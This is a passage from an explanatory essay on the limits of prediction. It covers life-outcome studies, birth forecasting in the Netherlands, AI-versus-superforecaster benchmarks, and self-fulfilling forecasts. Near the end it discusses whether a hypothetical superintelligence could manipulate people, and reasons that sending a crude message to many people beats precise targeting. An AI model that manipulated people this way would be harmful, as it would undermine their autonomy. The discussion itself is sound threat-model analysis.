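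Salganik doubted that a "13,001st variable" would make a large difference, since going from four variables to thousands had helped so little. He was less sure about adding families to the data, and said "who knows" what a million times as many would do.

### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They focused on children whose grades at 15 were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, but included some whose grades it had predicted well. None of the children were in the training data. The team held 114 interviews with 73 people, and the main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

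Lundberg and colleagues split the expected squared error into the same two parts as the Brier score. If Y is the outcome, X is everything the survey recorded and f(X) is the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term, *irreducible error*, is the information limit, meaning the variation in outcomes among people with identical survey answers. The second term, *learning error*, is how far the predictions are from the true average outcome for such people. It includes errors from having too few cases as well as from poor reasoning, so a faster computer might not reduce it much.

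Some of the events that seem to have mattered happened after the survey at age 9. Bella had a stable early childhood, with married parents who both had steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision, but in the term that counted for the study he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His GPA was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

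Charles's case also shows that the accuracy of a prediction depends on the outcome chosen. His grades were poor only for a short time, so their average over several years would have been closer to the prediction, just as a season's average temperature is easier to forecast than a single day's.

Other facts existed before age 9, but the survey did not record them or recorded them too crudely. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. The model predicted a GPA of 3.04, but hers was 3.75. Hennessey had answered on the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother had sometimes thrown her out or called the police.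 Her GPA was 1.25, well below the predicted 2.71.

These explanations come from hindsight. Many children lose a parent without dropping out, so a forecaster who knew about the death would still have been uncertain about Bella. The interviews also don't measure how much of the total error was irreducible. Lundberg and colleagues kept finding facts that each mattered to one family, such as a landlord who built a home gym for a boy interested in fitness. They found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

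Surveying more families reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions can reduce the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more to learn from the same number of families. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model with only individual effects and pairwise interactions would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that experts know enough to narrow the list much further. They expect better predictions mainly when the time horizon is very short or when a few facts, such as an earlier value of the same outcome, contain most of the information.

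### Lives as sequences of events

Government records can supply far more cases than a survey. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a model called life2vec on records from Denmark, a country of about six million people. The records cover health, education, jobs, income, addresses and working hours, with the date of each event. Life2vec represents each event as a list of numbers and learns from the order of events how they relate to one another, somewhat as a language model does with the words in a text.

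Savcisens and colleagues used it to predict outcomes from early death to details of personality, and report that it beat the best earlier models by a wide margin. This is evidence that the earlier models had not used all the information in the records. But a large gain over another model does not show how much uncertainty remains, and predicting early death is a different problem from predicting a teenager's grades.

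*LifeSentence* (2026) applies a 24-billion-parameter language model to surveys that question the same people repeatedly. Given each person's history up to a random point, the model predicted the next event and the person's age when it would happen. It got both right 35.3% of the time, about three times as often as the closest deep-learning baseline and more than twice as often as the next-best model. When it predicted the right event, its age estimate was off by 1.15 years on average, compared with at least 1.78 for the other models.

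The better model made a large difference here. But the next event may follow soon after the history ends, and some events, such as finishing school, come at fairly standard ages. Lundberg and colleagues expected short-range questions like this to be easier. All the models did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together. When the language model missed a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead, which suggests that it had often detected poor health without correctly predicting the outcome.

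Language models can also use information that fixed survey answers leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and found that predictions from the essays came close to or beat those from genetic data or expert assessments. The results were similar, but varied more, among the 1,618 people with complete data. However, an essay directly shows some of a child's ability, so predicting cognition from it partly measures the ability the child had when writing it.

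### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested old and new methods on the same question. The 147 researchers had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. The teams first used a long-running survey covering health, values, relationships and plans for children, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training set and 395 in the test set. A smaller group then used government records for all 5.9 million people in the age group, about 4 million of them for training. The records covered income, jobs, education, housing and family networks, in most cases since 1995.

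Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines *recall* (the share of actual births that the model predicted) and *precision* (the share of its predicted births that happened). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. In the records, 15% of people had a child. The best model's F1 was 0.59. For every 1,000 people, it predicted about 175 births, of which 96 happened, and it missed another 54.

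The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. It missed about the same share of births as the records model, but 91% of the births it predicted happened. Births were more common in the survey sample, at 22%, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But when Sivak and colleagues compared both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error, even though the survey data covered a thousand people and the official records available to the teams covered four million.

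The competition included several comparisons that change mainly one thing at a time:

| Change | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Records: train on about 4 million people instead of a sample the size of the survey | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Records: use life2vec or a language model instead of decision trees | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Survey: use people's stated plans for children instead of basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.64 |
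| Survey: use the best model instead of stated plans alone | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Survey: add the predictions of the best records model | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Training on data from more people improved the predictions, but almost all of the improvement came from the first 100,000. The winning models in both stages were ensembles of decision trees, an established method that adds up the predictions of many small sets of rules, each correcting the errors of those before it. The language model processed each person's records as ordinary text, an idea related to *The Book of Life approach* (2025). Neither the language model nor the version of life2vec adapted to the Dutch data predicted better than the decision trees.

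People's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child were the most useful information. Only 38% of the survey models beat a simple regression based on those answers alone. When Sivak and colleagues removed them from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially, so the other answers could not replace them. The last row of the table starts from a lower score because it covers only people whose survey answers the researchers could link to their official records. For this group, the records added information that the survey lacked.

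The demographic baseline's score of 0.25 understates how well the demographic facts predict births. The baseline predicts a birth only when its estimated probability is above 50%, which age, education and family status seldom justify. Predicting a birth for everyone in the survey would score about 0.36, and several teams had tuned their own cut-offs to raise F1. Some of the lead of the 0.76 may also be luck, because it was the best of 69 submissions and was measured on only 395 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.83.

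These results are stronger evidence of an information limit than those of the Fragile Families Challenge, because the sample is so large that a shortage of cases can't easily explain the failure. As in that challenge, very different methods reached similar scores, and combining them brought no gain. But a levelling-off with one set of methods doesn't rule out a better one. Each team could submit only once in the records stage, and the researchers caution that more computing power might change the result.

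### How much is chance

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well anyone could predict births if chance in human reproduction were the only obstacle. They simulated a population in which the only personal facts that mattered were age, having a partner and wanting a child within three years. Couples who wanted a child tried continuously, and the simulation randomly set how fertile they were, when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. Some couples who did not want a child had one because contraception failed.

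Suppose a couple start trying in January 2021 and have a 5% chance of conceiving each month. To have a baby by the end of 2023, they must conceive within about 27 months. Even if they keep trying as planned, the chance that they don't conceive in that time is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. A forecaster who knew all of this could say only that a birth was likely.

A model that used the three personal facts reached an F1 of 0.94 for a population like the survey's if 1% of births came from failed contraception. It reached 0.86 if all unplanned births, about 17% of the total, came from failed contraception. The equivalent scores for the records were 0.96 and 0.88. In the actual survey, 337 partnered women said they did not expect another child, and 12 of them had one within three years.

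If these assumptions are right, the best possible forecast from the survey scores between roughly 0.76 and 0.94, though, as in Klondike, nobody knows where in that range. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is probably too high, because real people change their minds, separate, or stop trying, and people without partners sometimes have children. But genes and the environment may explain some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random. For this reason, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that researchers should call an outcome unpredictable only relative to a particular set of information.

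At least one missing fact was obtainable, namely whether a pregnancy had already begun. A child born in the first nine months of 2021 was usually conceived before the data ended, so about a quarter of the births the teams had to predict came from pregnancies under way by then. Many of the parents already knew about them. Records of medical treatment and prescriptions could also have revealed many of these pregnancies, but the organisers withheld them because they were too sensitive.

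## World events: AI and expert forecasters close together

Elections, wars and interest rates depend on the decisions of many people, and forecasters have far fewer past cases to learn from than in the Dutch birth competition. Researchers measure how well people predict such events by holding tournaments in which many forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. A *superforecaster* is someone selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in these tournaments.

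AI forecasters, often called bots, are mostly programs built around large language models. A typical bot searches for recent news, asks one or more models for several forecasts and combines them. In three tests in 2026, the best bots did roughly as well as very good human forecasters. This could mean that both have reached the information limit, or that both still make avoidable mistakes of about the same size.

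### ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published one claim of a tie, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. A program writes half of them from data series such as share prices, interest rates and records of armed conflict. The other half come from forecasting sites and *prediction markets*, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the traders as a group give the event a probability of about 36%.

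The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems have since answered other questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, as Dominus explains in *The Copier Line* (2026). Suppose the market's probability is 70%, a forecaster's is 80%, and the event happens. The forecaster scores 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

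The Forecasting Research Institute found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value for Cassi's system, the top entry, was 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute describes its results as more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead, though finding no difference does not prove that there is none.

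Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On questions from data series, 17 newer entries ranked above them in early results. AI may have an advantage on these questions because a program can quickly look up a long series and calculate how often it has moved by a given amount.

### Two contests at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a Cup each season, open to people and bots. In the summer 2026 Cup, which ended on 5 September, bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It was the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers.

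A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part in any such contest. In the previous Cup, two people finished ahead of the best bot. The entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. The scoring rewards forecasters who were close to the right answer for longest, so a bot that updates its forecasts at any hour may outscore a person who reasons just as well but checks the news once a day.

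Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly in a series called FutureEval. It pays ten professionals with strong records to answer some of the same questions as the bots, and hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of these. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

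The teams' head-to-head score is based on log loss. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. The table combines earlier results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the summer result from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its last column shows what each average score would mean on a question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% chance.

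| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

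The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, and it is wide enough that either team could be better by several points. In spring, the difference between the teams on each question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, the teams would need roughly 1,300 shared questions for a one-point edge to be two standard errors from zero.

The professionals still did better than the bots individually. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer, four did. The best single bot in spring scored −4.5 against the professionals' team, and small teams of top bots did better, at around −2. Adding weaker bots made the forecast worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

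### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters who made those forecasts worked mostly alone and had little chance to update their answers. In the company's experience, discussion and updating are essential to good forecasting. Teams also beat individuals in earlier experiments.

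The difficulty adjustment only partly makes up for this. It uses the market as a link between the two sets of questions, so it assumes that beating the market was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the AI systems face a harder standard than the superforecasters did. The link also relies on little human data, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had an outcome by August 2026. No adjustment can show how well the superforecasters would have done in a team.

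A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier post about ForecastBench, made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's typical member. This complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 that would replace the old scores, but it might not let them work as a team.

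Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led the bots by a large margin in every season. The FutureEval results for spring and summer 2026 no longer support that. People and bots answered the same questions in the same season, so the comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline. This makes the results better evidence of a near-tie, at least for questions that resolve within a few months.

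### Market prices as a benchmark

On ForecastBench's market questions, each forecaster is given the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A bot can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated how much the price helps by comparing runs of the institute's own models on the same questions with and without it. The models' typical Brier score was about 0.10 with the price and about 0.235 without it, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so on average the models' own reasoning made their forecasts worse than the price alone.

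Dominus then tested 527 entries that had enough resolved questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the market. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate look because other people had named them before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi's system, which the institute had named because it already ranked high on market questions.

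The test is harsher than Dominus's summary suggests, because it compares each forecast with the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price the forecasters saw. By a more lenient standard, 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying the older price. But Dominus did not test how many of them did so by luck.

A market price can also be worse than the best possible forecast, because few people trade on the question or because correcting a small error would earn too little to justify tying up the money. The results suggest only that it is hard to know more than the traders do. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves very little room for improvement. If the true probability is 3%, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0291,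 and a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0295.

Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In September 2025 they gave a 100% probability to a cut that the market put in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. But the Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, which is a small sample, and a forecaster who rounds 95% up to 100% also looks better than the market whenever the likely outcome happens. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on past Fed decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices.

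### Whether the near-tie is a limit

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that predicts slower and more ordinary effects from AI than many people expect. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that forecasts of such events have a large irreducible error and that trained people are already close to that minimum.

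The results so far fit the prediction, since a tie is not a meaningful lead. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation implies that bots will stay at about this level however capable the underlying models become. But the results also fit the view that bots are still improving and happened to reach the human level in 2026. Two seasons are too few to tell which view is right. The bot team gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and its further gain of one point by summer could easily have been chance.

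Bots might also improve more slowly near the human level because they learn from text that people wrote, read news that people selected, and often see market prices that people set. A bot that combined all this perfectly could still beat any one person, but a bot that mostly imitates good forecasters would end up about as accurate as they are, wherever the information limit lies. Forecasters who reach similar scores may share the same weakness, as with the 160 teams that tried to predict children's lives.

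The two teams' forecasts in spring 2026 differed, so the teams either had different information or did not both make the best possible forecasts. But the differences were too small to matter much. Their standard deviation was 18 points, which implies that averaging the two teams' forecasts would have scored only about half a point above the average of their separate scores. Any large error that remains must therefore be one that both teams share.

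Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he judged that the models were close to the best people and argued that they keep improving as developers use more computation. The improvement may continue, but as in Stratego, comparisons with people don't show how close the models are to the best possible result.

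Reported trading profits are weak evidence that bots already forecast better than the market. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, another AI company, gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months. Both companies sell forecasts, so they have a reason to publicise their successes, and traders who lose money seldom announce it.

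The larger profit would require the stake to double almost sixteen times. If a million people each made sixteen double-or-nothing bets on fair coins, about fifteen of them would win every time. The developer may well have made many small trades with a real advantage, but you can't tell from the total alone. A record of every trade would be more informative, especially if it included the probability the bot gave beforehand and the price at the time. Even then, a profit from reacting to news a few seconds before other traders would be weak evidence of an ability to forecast months ahead.

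### Bias, noise and information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), by a team led by the statistician Ville Satopää, proposes dividing forecasting skill into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. *Information* is variation that is related to the outcomes, because the forecaster has evidence that distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't.

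Suppose a question has a 50% chance of "yes" before anyone looks at the evidence. The evidence raises the chance to 80% in half of cases and lowers it to 20% in the other half.

| Forecaster | Forecasts after favourable and unfavourable evidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the evidence correctly | 80% and 20% | 0.16 |
| Biased upwards by 10 points | 90% and 30% | 0.17 |
| Noisy, off by 20 points up or down at random | 60% or 100%, and 0% or 40% | 0.20 |
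| Ignores the evidence | 50% and 50% | 0.25 |
| Has better evidence | 90% and 10% | 0.09 |

Better reasoning can correct bias and noise without any new facts. Averaging the forecasts of four people whose noise is alike but independent gives an expected score of only 0.17. Satopää's team applied their model to a four-year tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored. Training people in probability, having them work in teams and identifying the most talented forecasters all improved accuracy, partly by reducing noise.

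Some of the bots' progress probably has a similar source. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own results and about 80 outside works, reports an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers. Among the winning bots, the feature most strongly linked to a better score was a rule that kept forecasts from getting too close to 0% or 100%. Such a rule adds no information, but a bot that forecasts 99% for events that happen 90% of the time loses about 14 points per question on Metaculus's scale, which is most of the gap between the bots and the professionals in mid-2025.

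The information part of the model measures what forecasters extract from the evidence, so it does not correspond exactly to the information limit. A forecaster can score badly on the information part because nobody knows the relevant facts, because the forecaster didn't look them up, or because the forecaster read them and missed their meaning. Only the first sets a limit that better forecasters couldn't overcome.

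Teams can also leave information unused even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that justifies a forecast of 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they justify odds of sixteen to one, or 94%. But the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Metaculus uses the median, which has the same weakness, so neither of its teams is likely to use everything its members know.

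### Better models, more news and more training

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, had six models forecast 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket using only the wording of each question, without any news. On the more recent half, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving the same forecast every time, equal to how often such questions resolve to "yes", would have scored 0.216.

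Newer and more expensive versions of Claude were no better. Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009. This doesn't quite show that larger models stopped improving, because Anthropic does not publish their sizes. The only known difference in size was between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.024 better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it was still not significantly better than the constant forecast.

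Sonnet 4.6 may also have learned the answers to some of the recent questions, because its training data runs to January 2026 and some of them resolved before then. It still did no better than the older Sonnet 4.5. A likely explanation is that the wording of a question contains limited information about the outcome, and these models had already used most of what they could. But the four models could also share the same errors. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices or expert forecasters. They expect internet access to improve the results.

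In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) varied both the information models received and how they were trained. They asked open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and gave models up to five relevant passages from news articles. The articles were at least a month older than the outcome, to avoid revealing the answer. The passages improved accuracy by 9–18% across several models. The missing facts were therefore available, and a model without search could not make up for them by reasoning longer.

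They also trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions from past news, rewarding it for correct answers and calibrated probabilities. On 302 later questions, it was competitive with much larger models, including one with 120 billion parameters. All the models received the same articles, so the small model's gain came mainly from using them better. Some of the gain may have come from facts it learned in training, because the training questions covered events up to April 2025 and the test questions started in May.

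News does not always make a model's forecasts more accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions with and without news from before each question's creation date. With the news, accuracy mostly rose in finance and fell in entertainment and technology. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance questions, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment questions. Each category had only 25 questions, so each of these changes amounts to seven answers.

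Their examples show how news misled the models. One question asked whether applications for MATS, a research training programme, would open in March. Without news, a model correctly said yes. After a search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, the model changed its answer to no. Another model read headlines about possible tariffs of 150% on China and started to treat them as likely. A perfect reasoner would never do worse on average with extra information, because it could recognise and ignore irrelevant articles. So when news makes a model less accurate, the cause is faulty reasoning or bad luck.

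Bots in the Metaculus contests choose their own sources. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winners used about 1.7 research sources on average and the others 1.0. But people who build better bots may also pay for more sources, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra sources caused the better results. Good supporting software, such as search tools and rules for combining forecasts, improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The British company Mantic tries to gain information its competitors lack by giving its bot paywalled data that ordinary models can't easily read.

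These studies are compatible. When the available information is fixed and very small, using a better model soon improves forecasts little. Giving a model more relevant facts can improve its forecasts, and training then helps it use those facts. None of the studies measures how much a bot with both the facts and the training could still improve, and Chandak and colleagues say that nobody knows how accurate predictions of social events can get.

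### Secret decisions and close contests

Some events depend on a decision that only a few people know about. The Federal Reserve gives strong hints before it changes interest rates to avoid surprising markets, so its decisions are often easy to forecast a week ahead. A government that plans a surprise attack hides its plans and may spread false signs. More computing can help an outsider interpret satellite pictures or troop movements, but it cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary exercise if the preparations look exactly the same. A spy with access to the plans could then know more than the best outside forecaster.

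The same problem occurs in sport, where clubs keep their team selections secret until shortly before a match. In fantasy football, people pick a squad of real footballers and score points based on how those footballers perform. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026), a Reuters report, found that seven teams run by chatbots averaged 499 points over eight rounds, against 502 for an average human player and about 75 more for the top 1,000. A former champion told Reuters that the models most often misjudge how long each footballer will play, which depends on injuries and the coach's choices.

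Close contests stay uncertain even when forecasters know a lot about both sides. Suppose polls measure the gap between two candidates with a typical total error of 3 percentage points. A candidate who leads by 6 points has about a 98% chance of winning, and the expected Brier score is about 0.02. With equally accurate polls and a lead of 1 point, the chance is 63% and the expected score is 0.23, close to that of a coin-toss forecast. Polling more people would reduce the error from small samples, but not the error from voters who refuse to answer or change their minds on the day.

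A forecaster's average score therefore depends heavily on which questions a contest includes. In the tests by Li and colleagues, each Claude model's Brier score differed by 0.07 to 0.10 between its best and worst subjects, several times the largest difference between any two models. Sport was the worst subject for three of the four models. A bot with a better average than another may have had more one-sided questions, so a fair comparison requires both to answer the same ones.

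### Rare events and distant dates

Forecasters can rarely check their probabilities for rare events. Suppose a type of disaster has a 3% chance of happening in any given case. One forecaster correctly says 3% each time and another says 1%. The second forecaster underestimates the danger by a factor of three, but their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004. The difference would be two standard errors from zero only after about 1,200 independent cases, including roughly 36 disasters. No one will ever have that many cases of an event that happens once in a generation, so nobody can tell whether a low forecast reflects good judgement or a gap in the forecaster's knowledge.

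The cases are often not independent either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. For example, in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. A good forecaster should be wrong on about one in twenty such forecasts. But many forecasts about AI depend on the same trend, so a single mistake about that trend can make all of them wrong. A long list of failures may then provide little more evidence than one failure.

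Forecasts also get worse for more distant dates, because more of the events that will decide the outcome have not happened yet. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times. Skill therefore extended the useful range about fivefold. This suggests that ordinary forecasters at 300 days were far from the limit set by missing information, but it doesn't show how far the superforecasters were from that limit.

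The recent tests of AI provide little evidence about its accuracy over longer periods. A Metaculus Cup lasts about four months, and capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years. A good short-term record may not show whose long-term forecasts to believe, either. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The typical superforecaster put the chance that humanity would die out by 2100 at 1%, while the typical expert put it at 6%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 of the short-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimate.

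### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. If a trusted forecaster says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the forecaster says that an epidemic will probably spread, people may stay at home and prevent the spread.

Let q be the published probability of an event and f(q) the true probability once people have reacted to the forecast. A published forecast is correct only if q = f(q). Suppose that an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding if nobody expects it to, and that defenders prepare more as the published forecast rises, so that f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. Publishing a forecast of 80% would lower the true chance to 32%, making the forecast wrong. The correct forecast is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

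In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists under fairly general conditions if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. If their reactions jump, a correct public forecast may not exist. Suppose defenders do nothing when the forecast probability of a successful attack is below 50%, but prepare fully when it is 50% or more, which cuts the true probability from 80% to 20%. Publishing any forecast below 50% makes the true probability 80%, and publishing one of 50% or more makes it 20%. Even a forecaster who knows every relevant fact and has unlimited computing power can't publish a correct forecast in this case.

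A question can also have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic, and that they panic whenever the published forecast is 50% or more. A published forecast of either 10% or 90% would then match the bank's actual chance of failing. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a forecaster who cared only about that score would have no reason to prefer either, though the bank's customers would prefer the 10% forecast.

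The forecaster can avoid part of the problem by publishing a *conditional* forecast, such as an 80% chance of success if the defenders do nothing and 20% if they prepare. This is also more useful to someone who has to decide what to do. But only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody will observe the outcome under the other. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

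Conditional forecasts can also be correct but misleading. An opposition party may be more likely to win when the economy is already weak. A forecast that the economy will probably be weak if the opposition wins could then be accurate even if the party would do no harm. To find the party's effect, a forecaster would have to compare cases that differ only in who won, and there are no such cases in the historical record.

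The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure how likely an outcome is under each choice. They can then score an AI's forecasts for both choices. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real politics.

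## Whether these limits would hold back a superintelligence

The best bots forecast world events about as well as very good human forecasters, but future systems may reason far better than any person. Such a hypothetical system, called a *superintelligence*, would still face information limits. Without the key, it could not decrypt a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad. In Minesweeper, it could not tell which of two covered squares hides the last mine if the clues fit both. Some writers expect such limits to keep its advantage over people small in important areas, while others expect it to find ways around them.

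### From pinball to people

Heninger and Johnson consider a system that has unlimited thinking power and memory but must obey the laws of physics, because any limit on such a system also applies to weaker ones. Their companion page at AI Impacts, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for improvement, since most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess left plenty of room, and computers have been better than the best human players since 1997. In pinball, the ball's path becomes unpredictable after a few bounces, so a superintelligence could not plan much further ahead than a person.

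They then argue that some human behaviour may be hard to predict in the way pinball is, which would make people harder to manipulate. They are much more confident in the early steps of this argument than in the later ones.

| Claim | How sure Heninger and Johnson are |
|---|---|
| Nobody can predict the details of a chaotic system for long | They consider this proven for any system known to be chaotic |
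| Neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically | They cite evidence for this, but note that the same neurons can also behave non-chaotically |
| Some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable | "Likely" |
| People need this chaos for some of their abilities | "Plausible" |
| Even a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate | It "might" |

According to AI Impacts, small errors in predicting a chaotic neuron typically grow large in less than a second. If so, even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon differ from the original in its detailed activity. Nobody knows whether such differences affect people's decisions or average out, as the motions of air molecules average out to a steady pressure.

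Unpredictable behaviour is also weak evidence that manipulation would fail. Chaos could make it impossible for a superintelligence to simulate someone's brain, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. But ordinary manipulators manage without a simulation. A salesperson watches how a customer reacts and adjusts, and a swindler can send the same message to many people. If 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of being fooled by a message, the chance that it fools none of them is about 1 in 23,000, even though nobody can say whom it will fool. Chaos would therefore be better protection against a precise, long-term plan aimed at a particular person than against a crude plan aimed at a crowd.

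AI Impacts acknowledges that people are often predictable and suggests several reasons. The relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, or the chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict others by imagining themselves in the same situation, because their brains work in similar ways. Heninger and Johnson propose studying the most effective human brainwashing to see how far manipulation can go, but had not done so.

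### How much regularity is left to find

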